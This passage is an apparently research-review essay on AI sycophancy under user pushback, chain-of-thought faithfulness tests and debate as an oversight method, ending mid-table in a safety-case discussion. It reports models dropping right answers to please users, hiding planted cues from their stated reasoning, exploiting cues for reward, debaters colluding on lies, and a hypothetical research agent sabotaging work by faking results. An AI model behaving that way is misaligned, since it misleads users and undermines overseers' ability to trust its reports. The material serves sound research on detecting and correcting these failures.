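Identifying those cases is hard because even an objection without an argument can be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are right, and users object to 8 of the right ones and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. An answer that draws an objection is then more likely wrong than right, so the model should check it again. If users instead object to every answer, as the scripts in these tests do, an objection leaves the chance that the answer is right at 80%. When a user writes "Are you sure?", the model usually can't distinguish between these two kinds of user.

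Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct, because a good source can be wrong and a baseless assertion can be true. This seems right for justification, but it is awkward for benchmarks, which score answers against a key. For example, the 2026 benchmark *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* can give a model a document that supports one new answer and a user who insists on another, so one can tell from the reply which of them the model followed, if either. But the document is deliberately false, and the benchmark counts a model as stubborn if it keeps its original answer after reading the document, even if that answer was true.

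A finer measure would track the model's confidence as well as its answer. Confidence should rise with supporting evidence, fall with contrary evidence and stay the same when the evidence is irrelevant. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Both became more confident when given good evidence, but irrelevant passages often made them less confident. On GSM8K, misleading evidence raised GPT-3.5's stated confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. These are old models, and the result is mainly useful as a warning that a model's confidence may not reflect the quality of the reasons it is given.

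### Counting both directions

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, counted both kinds of change in four commercial and open models. Each model answered 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and then received the reply "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!"

| Model | Right answers dropped, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected, "Are you sure?" | Right answers dropped, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected, "You are wrong!" |
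|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all its right answers and corrected the largest share of its wrong ones, the best result on both measures. GPT-5.2 gave up right answers far more often after a mild question than after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers after the question but gave up 71% of them after the contradiction. Which of these two models ranks higher therefore depends on which phrase the test uses.

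The summary score that Saadat and Nemzer propose doesn't show such differences, because it equals the average of accuracy before and after the challenge. A model that got everything right and then dropped every answer would score 50 out of 100, as would one that got everything wrong and then corrected every answer.

Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) changed about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones after pushback, but only about 13% of their wrong answers to right ones. This gap alone doesn't show a bias towards error, because random switching on four-option questions would produce nearly the same ratio. Every switch away from a right answer lands on a wrong one, but only a third of random switches away from a wrong answer land on the right one. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026),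 which covers eight models from two families, the two rates became about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. That is better than chance, though equal rates still lower accuracy if a model starts with more right answers than wrong ones.

The same work found that results can depend on how researchers count replies that withdraw an answer without giving another. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, including these replies in the count reversed the difference between emotional and plain pushback, although the new difference was not statistically significant.

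### Does resistance cost openness?

"Are you sure?" gives a model no reason to change its answer, so any correction that follows comes from the model rechecking its own answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave models reasons to change. When a model was right, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked if the model was sure. When it was wrong, it received a note with relevant evidence, such as a passage from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B dropped 70.5% of its right answers after the user's suggestion and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after reading the note. Qwen3 8B dropped only 17.1% and corrected 53.7%. All four models in the study made fewer corrections when the prompt presented the same note as the user's own opinion.

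The team then used DPO to train the models to keep right answers under pressure, but this often made them ignore evidence too. On a set of fact-checking questions, the training cut Llama 3.1's rate of giving way by 32.9 points and its rate of correction after reading the note by 53.7 points. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training improved both rates. Training on both goals together still failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The study's test of whether models use evidence was also fairly easy, because some of the notes more or less stated the answer, and a model could use them without weighing an argument.

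Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar pattern in frontier models from 2026. They added a claim to each question and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. The model had got half of the questions wrong, and for those the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's claim 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 would look far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it barely distinguished between the user and the trustworthy source. Sonnet 5 followed the trustworthy source more often, but it also followed the user most of the time. Telling the models not to defer to the user made them less responsive to both.

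This may have little to do with pleasing the user. The models moved about as far towards the user's false claim when told that only a private grader would see their answer. In two small open models, the researchers also zeroed 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers. These models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities hardly changed.

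*Room to Reconsider* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation for part of the trade-off. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, resistance to pushback traded off against willingness to accept correction when replies were too short for the models to finish reasoning. When replies could be longer, this link disappeared, and in most settings the models corrected their own errors more than they gave up right answers. However, the challenge in these tests contained no argument, so the models only had to check their own work. More reasoning may help less against a clever objection. On Au and Noronha's philosophical arguments, GPT-OSS 20B, an open OpenAI model, backed down on 26 of 90 items at its low reasoning setting and 33 at its medium one. The difference is too small to mean much, but it shows no sign of improvement with more reasoning.

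## Are the reasons a model states the reasons behind its answer?

A model that defends its answer well may still have reached it for reasons it never mentions. To test for this, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is B", and find the questions where the cue changes the model's answer. On those questions, they know the cue influenced the answer, so they can check whether the stated reasons mention it.

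### Planted cues

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 for chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which the correct option always came in the same position in the prompt. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the position.

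Those models are long out of date, and developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these reasoning models with six kinds of cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains of thought that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation was not a sign of honesty. When a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit such cues for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

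Young extended the test to 12 open models, most of them newer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with each of six cues pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases, a written cue moved the model to the wrong option. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the chain of thought in each of these cases showed that the answer depended on the cue. Sonnet 4 judged that it did in 69.7% of them, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method searched for telltale words first and sent only the unclear cases to three AI judges.

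| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation, you … selected" this option | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data on the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

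The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged cue under one method and the most acknowledged under the other. The word search counted any mention of the professor, even if the model said it reached the answer independently, while the judge had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor. The judge's question is stricter and closer to faithfulness but harder to answer from the text, and Young did not check either method against human labels. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly double the Anthropic team's figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgement. Differences of this size make it hard to give any model a single faithfulness rate.

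On average, a rougher keyword count found mentions of the cue in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final replies, which are often all that a user reads. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as suppression. However, the prompt asked the models only to select an option, so some replies may have contained few reasons at all.

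Getting a model to mention cues more often doesn't necessarily make it more faithful. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines a method that changes a model's internal activity to make it acknowledge cues. The paper warns that the model may start to mention cues it did not use, or may use the misleading cue more because the method increases its attention to that cue. Even with the method applied, models used a cue without saying so at rates from about 19% to 77%, depending heavily on the cue.

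### What a missing cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that cue tests treat an explanation as false when it is only incomplete, as any short account of a decision is. They ran the usual cue test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then put those chains through two other tests, which a chain passed if the model's answer changed. One test replaced the whole chain with three dots. The other trained the model to forget single steps of its reasoning, then had it answer without a chain of thought. On some models, more than half of the chains classed as unfaithful passed one of these tests, which suggests that the written reasoning mattered to the answer even though it omitted the cue.

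This shows that the rest of the reasoning can still matter when the model leaves out a cue. But it does little to help a reader tell whether the model was following the professor, because a chain of thought can affect the answer by supplying a convenient argument for the professor's choice.

Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one mentioned the cue. For one model given the professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% with 16 samples, which they take as a sign that single explanations were just too short to include everything. But a model that mentions the professor only 13% of the time will do so at least once in 16 independent attempts about 89% of the time, and a user normally reads only one explanation. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models, and extra samples hardly helped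 with cues hidden in data or in visual marks.

There is better evidence that models show their reasoning when they need to write it down. A model can use a clue such as "the answer is B" without writing anything about it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore used clues that take some work to decipher in its study *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). One was a software note giving the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The questions were mathematics problems that the models could not solve unaided, with whole numbers as answers to make guessing impractical. Of the 21,272 attempts in which a model could not have used the clue without written reasoning, only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its main steps nor mentioning the clue.

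This standard is looser than the one in the Anthropic tests. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model claims it dreamt that it should multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, METR counts the reasoning as faithful by the looser standard because it includes the steps, even though the dream is invented. Models often failed the strict standard, which requires them to admit using the clue, even when the clue was hard. The looser standard may be enough for someone monitoring a model. Another model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not.

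METR had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them mention the clues more. The models date from 2025, and the results may not apply to newer ones, since OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026. The finding offers users limited reassurance, because a model needs written steps to decode a puzzle but not to detect which answer the user seems to favour. Training on approval might encourage models to be influenced by that preference.

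### Predicting the next answer

Cue tests detect when a model leaves out something that the researchers planted. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will behave. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation was a poor guide to how it decides, even though the answer about penguins is correct.

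Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property counterfactual simulatability. People read a model's explanation and infer how it would answer several related questions it has not yet answered, called counterfactuals, leaving out any that the explanation does not settle. The explanation's precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's later answers. In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said the opposite.

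Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now obsolete, had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations. Chen and colleagues concluded that training on human approval might not make explanations more precise. That seems right, since a rater who sees only one answer and its explanation can't tell whether the model contradicts that explanation on the next question.

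Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because a reader might have guessed most of the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measured how well other models could predict an answer with and without the explanation. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, their measure is

$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

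If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 87% with it, the explanation removes 7 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 35%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative gain.

The team tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly on real records. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, explain its answer, and then judge a second patient who differs in at most two respects, such as age and type of chest pain. Five other models tried to predict the second judgement. Explanations improved these predictions for all 18 models, with average gains between 11% and 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the second judgement wrong after reading them.

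The gain was smallest on moral dilemmas, at 6%, against 43% on diabetes records. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men. The principle sounds like a good justification for the first choice, and only the second shows that something else influenced the model. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this dilemma. On the income and breast cancer records, though, misleading explanations were associated more with features relevant to the task, such as education, than with sex, race or age. This suggests that models often have trouble describing how they weigh relevant facts, and that concealed prejudice is not the main cause of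 misleading explanations.

Any sensible explanation might produce some of the gain, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so a model's explanations seem to contain some information about itself that other models' explanations lack. But explanations from other models produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of what a reader learns from an explanation would apparently also appear in any capable model's explanation of the same answer.

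*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that explanations also help people. Participants saw a robot's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, before and after reading its explanation. The explanation improved their predictions. It also improved those of AI judges, by about 31 points on average for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Judges could decline to predict, so part of the improvement may come from a greater willingness to guess. Explanations written after the answer helped the AI judges slightly more than chains of thought written before it. Chen and colleagues had also found little advantage for chains of thought, so explanations written afterwards are not necessarily less informative about a model's behaviour.

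Larger models do better on some of these tests. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether the input edits that a model said would change its answer did change it. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in the share of edits that worked. Mayne and colleagues found that size helped within two families of open models but saw no clear trend among commercial ones, and Young found almost no relation between size and acknowledging cues. These results need not conflict, because knowing what would change an answer is a different ability from admitting what did change it.

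None of this shows that RLHF makes explanations less faithful. Mayne and colleagues compared training stages in only one model, Olmo 3, and its faithfulness may even have increased after the initial training on text.

### Moral principles and moral choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, make a stronger claim about the effect of training on moral reasons. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to abstract principles and universal ethics. Thirteen models responded to six dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, and an AI judge assigned each response to a stage. The judge placed 86% of responses at the two highest stages. About 20% of people are at those stages, and roughly half are at Stage 4, where rules and social order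 matter most. The models' stages hardly varied from one dilemma to the next.

Some models' choices also did not seem to fit the principles. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B showed the largest gaps, using the language of Stages 5 and 6 to defend choices that the study associates with Stages 3 and 4. For most models, reasons and choices broadly matched. The paper's name for the overall pattern is "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training on approval has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning behind it.

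The evidence for that cause is weak. The study found no significant effect of training type on moral stage (*p* = 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05), and it did not compare any model before and after RLHF. Kasat and colleagues also concede that the argument may be circular. Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what RLHF rewards, such as appeals to rights and human dignity, so a high score may only mean that the two share a vocabulary. They offer Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, as a partial control, saying that it had less moral training and scored lower. But in their results it averaged stage 5.33, higher than both GPT-4o (5.22) and Qwen3-32B (5.00), a general model of similar size.

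The mismatch between principles and choices is more relevant to faithfulness, but Kohlberg's stages are a poor way to measure it. They classify the reasons people give, and a person at almost any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so the choice itself doesn't clearly have a stage. The swerving car case is better evidence because the model broke the principle it had stated.

### Does a justification have to be faithful?

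Barez and colleagues hold that reasons justify an answer only if they are sound, disclose everything relevant that caused the answer, and made a difference to it. If replacing a step with its opposite would not change the model's answer, the step was irrelevant and doesn't belong in the justification. By this standard, carrying the 1 does not justify the model's answer to 36 + 59.

Barez and colleagues also describe the opposing view. A model might diagnose a patient by matching the case to similar ones in its training data, then explain the diagnosis with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can still check whether it supports the diagnosis, given the patient's symptoms and test results. Similarly, a mathematician may guess a theorem from a few examples and find the proof months later, and no one rejects the proof for coming after the guess. Barez and colleagues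 reply that such explanations encourage too much trust in high-stakes settings and can hide biases that only the actual computation would reveal.

Both sides have a point, because they are concerned with different conclusions. Reasons that a doctor can fully check support the conclusion that this patient has this disease, regardless of where they came from. But if those reasons played no part in the system's diagnosis, they are not evidence that it diagnoses patients well and will continue to, just as GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was not evidence of what it would do next.

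Checking a proof is the clearest use that does not need faithfulness. If every step follows, the theorem is true, even if the prover copied the proof or began with the conclusion. Predicting a model's behaviour does need faithfulness, or at least the kind that Mayne and colleagues measure, and so does checking for discrimination. Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman's loan application and cites her income, which is below the bank's limit. The reason is true and supports the decision. But if the model approves men with the same income, income does not explain the rejection, and fixing the problem requires knowing what does.

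Most questions people ask an assistant fall between a proof and a forecast, because the reader can check some of the reasons but must trust the rest. For example, a model might tell a user that two drugs are safe together because three trials found no interaction. The user may be able to confirm that the trials exist, but not that the model chose them fairly. It would then help to know whether the model relied on the trials or on a hint in the question that the user had already taken both drugs. Unfaithfulness matters more when the reader can check a smaller share of the reasons.

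Faithful reasons can also fail to justify an answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning from which another model can predict their answers to related questions. In one example, the user's opinion leads a model to answer "no" to a moral question it would otherwise have answered "yes". Before training, the model's reasoning did not mention the user. After training, the model argued for "yes", stated that it was deferring to the user's opinion, and answered "no". The new explanation is far more faithful, but it gives almost no reason to believe the answer. It is still useful, because a reader can see that the answer came from deference and look at the argument for "yes" instead.

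### Computing the answer from the reasons

One way to avoid the dispute is to build a system in which the stated reasons determine the answer. Young describes an early example, Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a computer program and the program's output becomes the answer. The program is an accurate account of the last step, but the method works only for questions a model can express as a program.

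Argumentative LLMs apply the same idea to ordinary claims. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. A fixed formula, not the model, then combines the strengths into a verdict. In a simple version, the claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument of strength *s* and one opposing argument of strength *a*:

$$\text{verdict} = 0.5 + 0.5\,(s - a)$$

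With *s* at 0.8 and *a* at 0.6, the verdict is 0.6, and the system accepts the claim because this is above 0.5. If a user shows that the supporting argument misreads a study and lowers its strength, *s*, to 0.3, the verdict falls to 0.35 and the system rejects the claim. The user can therefore change the answer by correcting a reason, which an ordinary chain of thought does not guarantee.

The guarantee applies only after the arguments and their strengths are set. A model might score an argument highly because it or the user already favours the conclusion, and the formula would carry that bias into the verdict. The design can also reduce accuracy. A model asked directly can draw on everything it learned in training, including patterns it cannot put into words, but in this design anything that isn't stated as an argument has no effect on the verdict. If the model misjudges the strength of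 one argument, the formula may also give the wrong verdict on a question the model would have answered correctly if asked directly.

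## How is a debate supposed to test a justification?

In an argumentative LLM, one model writes the arguments on both sides, whereas in debate a second player gains whenever it exposes a bad argument by the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions that people cannot judge unaided.

Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose whoever said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both debaters can be copies of the same model, which keeps them equally strong. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

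Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think the choice depends on, not the full case for either place.

Neither debater has to argue for something false, and both may give the same answer, though most experiments assign the sides so that one debater must defend a wrong answer. The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth should be a debater's best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical matter that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. They also hope that training can find this honest strategy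 without making the models less capable.

Debate therefore puts a model's reasons through something like the objection test. The opponent has an incentive to find good objections, and a judge decides who wins. Debate does not test faithfulness, because a debater can win with a sound reason that had nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

### Finding one wrong figure in 1,024

Alice claims that 1,024 expenses add up to £512,300. The true total is £512,000, but the judge has no time to add them all up. So Alice must state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to her total. Since the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong subtotal, Alice splits it into two groups of 256, and so on. After ten rounds a single expense is left. Alice says it was £400, but the judge checks the receipt and finds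 it was £100.

Spreading the error over several expenses would not help Alice, because Bob can always follow a wrong subtotal down to a wrong figure. If her total and subtotals are all correct, Bob cannot win, since every path ends at a receipt that matches. The judge does ten additions and reads one receipt. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting the prime numbers below a limit, where the judge ends up testing one number.

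The method assumes that Bob knows which half is wrong. If only one expense is wrong and he guesses, he has a one in two chance of being right in each round and a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the error. The method also assumes that the question can be split into parts that combine by a rule the judge can apply. Addition is such a rule, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether conclusions that rest on many different kinds of evidence can be split this way. Finally, the judge must be able to trust the receipt, because two debaters can't usefully argue about a fact the judge can't check, such as the result of a coin toss when nobody shows the coin.

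Alice also has to commit to her figures before Bob chooses. In the 2018 paper's one experiment, two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the lying program had to name its digit first, and 74.4% when it didn't have to.

### What perfect debaters could settle

To analyze debate using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, *H*, that reads the debate and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. *H* runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length *n* of the question, such as *n*³. For a question of 100 symbols, *n*³ is a million steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, far too many for any computer.

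On its own, such a judge can settle only the questions it can work out itself. If one model proposes an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. Irving and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning with a single model. RLHF is of this kind, since the rater has to recognise a good answer on seeing it. With a second model that may reply, the judge can settle questions *q* of the form

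$$\exists x\, \forall y \; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, Alice can make some statement *x* such that the judge accepts her answer whatever Bob replies. Each further round adds another "there is a statement" or "whatever the reply". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

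Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is one such problem. A novice cannot say whether a position is winning for black, and the tree of possible continuations is too large to search. But if two perfect players play on from that position, the novice only has to check that they follow the rules and count the score.

The theorem assumes an ideal game in which the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move. The designer can choose a suitable judge for each problem, and that judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy, which seems right. It shows that a weak judge need not limit what debate can settle, but it is not evidence that any particular person is a good enough judge.

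### Debaters with limited time

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power ignores the fact that finding a flaw can take far more work than planting one, which makes obfuscated arguments possible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with unlimited time. In one version, Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with the length of the work. The debaters may also question separate copies of each other that cannot communicate, which makes a false story harder to keep consistent.

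People do not always agree about a step, so a second version allows for differing judgements. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study as badly flawed. She must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, so she gains nothing by presenting a debatable decision as certain.

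This version works only if small shifts in people's judgements do not add up to a large shift in the final answer. If *K* measures how much such shifts can grow, the number of judgements needed rises with *K*². That number does not depend on the length of the work, but with the constants in the published protocol and *K* at 1, raters would still have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times. Such constants are chosen to make the proof work, and practical versions would presumably need far fewer judgements.

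The more important restriction is that the result covers only work that a person could check in full, given enough time. If a model recognises a disease from patterns it cannot put into steps, Bob has no step to dispute.

### How much the judge has to check

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge can get away with reading. They count bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, and call the minimum the debate query complexity, DQC. For a calculation *f* that takes *s* elementary steps,

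$$\mathrm{DQC}(f) \le \log_2 s + 3$$

Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one step. Naming one of 1,024 steps takes ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge reads Bob's ten bits, then three more for that step's result and two inputs.

If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for an input of a million bits. The paper presents 20 bits as roughly enough for a problem of any complexity, which is slightly optimistic because its own upper limit grows with the length of the calculation and reaches 63 bits for 10¹⁸ steps. Both numbers are tiny, but most of those bits only specify where the judge should look, and deciding whether a study is sound may take a person all day. The result also again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and leaves open how much the judge's reading would shrink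 without it.

In all these designs, Bob has to find the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement for some arguments. Say Alice defends a statistical assumption on the grounds that most sound studies support it, and claims that two-thirds do. If most do not, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of those she counted as support. Bob can check one of that group at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a study she misreported. If she had claimed 50 studies out of 99, one false report could reverse the result, and he might have to check all 50. The rules therefore let Bob object that a claim is too fragile, in which case Alice loses.

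A quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this fragility. It is 4 in the two-thirds case, matching the one in four chance. If an argument has *d* levels of claims and sub-claims, and none is more fragile than ρ, then

$$P(\text{a false claim loses}) \ge \rho^{-d}$$

With ρ at 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 repeated debates would catch it 95% of the time. Checking everything, with 99 sub-claims at each level, would take 970,299 judgements. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only use human judgement by asking for it.

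This method works badly for the sum of 1,024 expenses. One wrong subtotal is enough to make the total wrong, so ρ is 2 in each of the ten rounds, and a Bob who picks blindly is back to a chance of 1 in 1,024. Long proofs have the same weakness, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. So debate needs either an opponent that can find the flaw or an argument whose conclusion could still hold despite a few flaws, and for many important arguments neither is guaranteed.

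### Consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF

Measuring what the opponent adds requires comparing debate with a setup that has no opponent. This is usually consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, someone without expertise has to evaluate an expert they cannot trust, and nobody else points out the expert's mistakes. The study let the consultant write twice as much as each debater, so that judges had the same amount to read in consultancy as in debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also used consultancy, giving the consultant three rounds of up to 100 words to persuade the judge.

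Consultancy is a harsh stand-in for an assistant trained with RLHF, because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time. An ordinary assistant chooses its own answer, so if it is right 80% of the time, a judge who always believes it will be too. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without beating a good assistant trained with RLHF.

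Judges in a debate also hear both sides, which might help them even if the debaters never answered each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this effect from that of refutation by comparing debate with double consultancy, where the judge reads one consultant's case for each answer. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should come from refutation, which is what the 2018 premise is about.

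### When the judge is fallible

Like a model trained with RLHF, a debater earns its reward by persuading a judge. Training may therefore make debaters more persuasive, and they can still exploit the judge's biases. Irving and colleagues admit that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous.

Irving and colleagues propose rewarding the other debater for exposing misleading arguments. In the earlier example, raters approved 70% of polished wrong answers. RLHF rewards that polish because nobody gains by pointing out the mistakes. In a debate, the opponent can easily beat a polished wrong answer, provided that it can make the judge see the mistake. Irving and colleagues also considered rewarding both debaters when they seem honest, but concluded that the two could then collude on lies that fit together.

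This reply is good as long as the judge can recognise a refutation. If the judge holds a false belief that no argument will shift, the debater who tells the truth loses. Both debaters then learn to give the false answer, and the judge hears no objection to it. The result is the same as under RLHF, except that the answer now appears to have survived scrutiny. People do tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which is known as belief bias. Irving and colleagues suggest using panels of judges, choosing or training better ones, and keeping debate away from questions that people judge badly.

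The rules are also unnatural for judges to follow. A debater should lose if one flaw is exposed, because the opponent need not answer every point to win. But a judge who has heard one moving argument and one bad one may still believe the moving one.

Occasional mistakes by the judge may do more harm than one would expect. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem in which the debaters see only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. It constructs problems that a learner can master after *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge errs in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees labels that are occasionally wrong, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate of wrong labels, but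 in these problems it may never fall that low. These problems are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the training of language models, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge's rare errors will average out.

### From winning debates to honest behaviour

Even if honesty is the best way to win a debate, a developer would have to show that a particular model has learned to be honest and will stay that way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need. It considers a hypothetical AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre and might sabotage the work, for example by faking results. The agent is trained through debate, runs for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends out a paper, after which the company resets the data centre. The argument has four claims.

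| Claim | Intended support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | Further training brings little gain, and the model is not avoiding winning moves | No known way to show that it is not avoiding them |
| Debaters who play this well are rarely wrong | A proof about the rules of the debate, and tests of human judges | Systematic human error, and fragile arguments |
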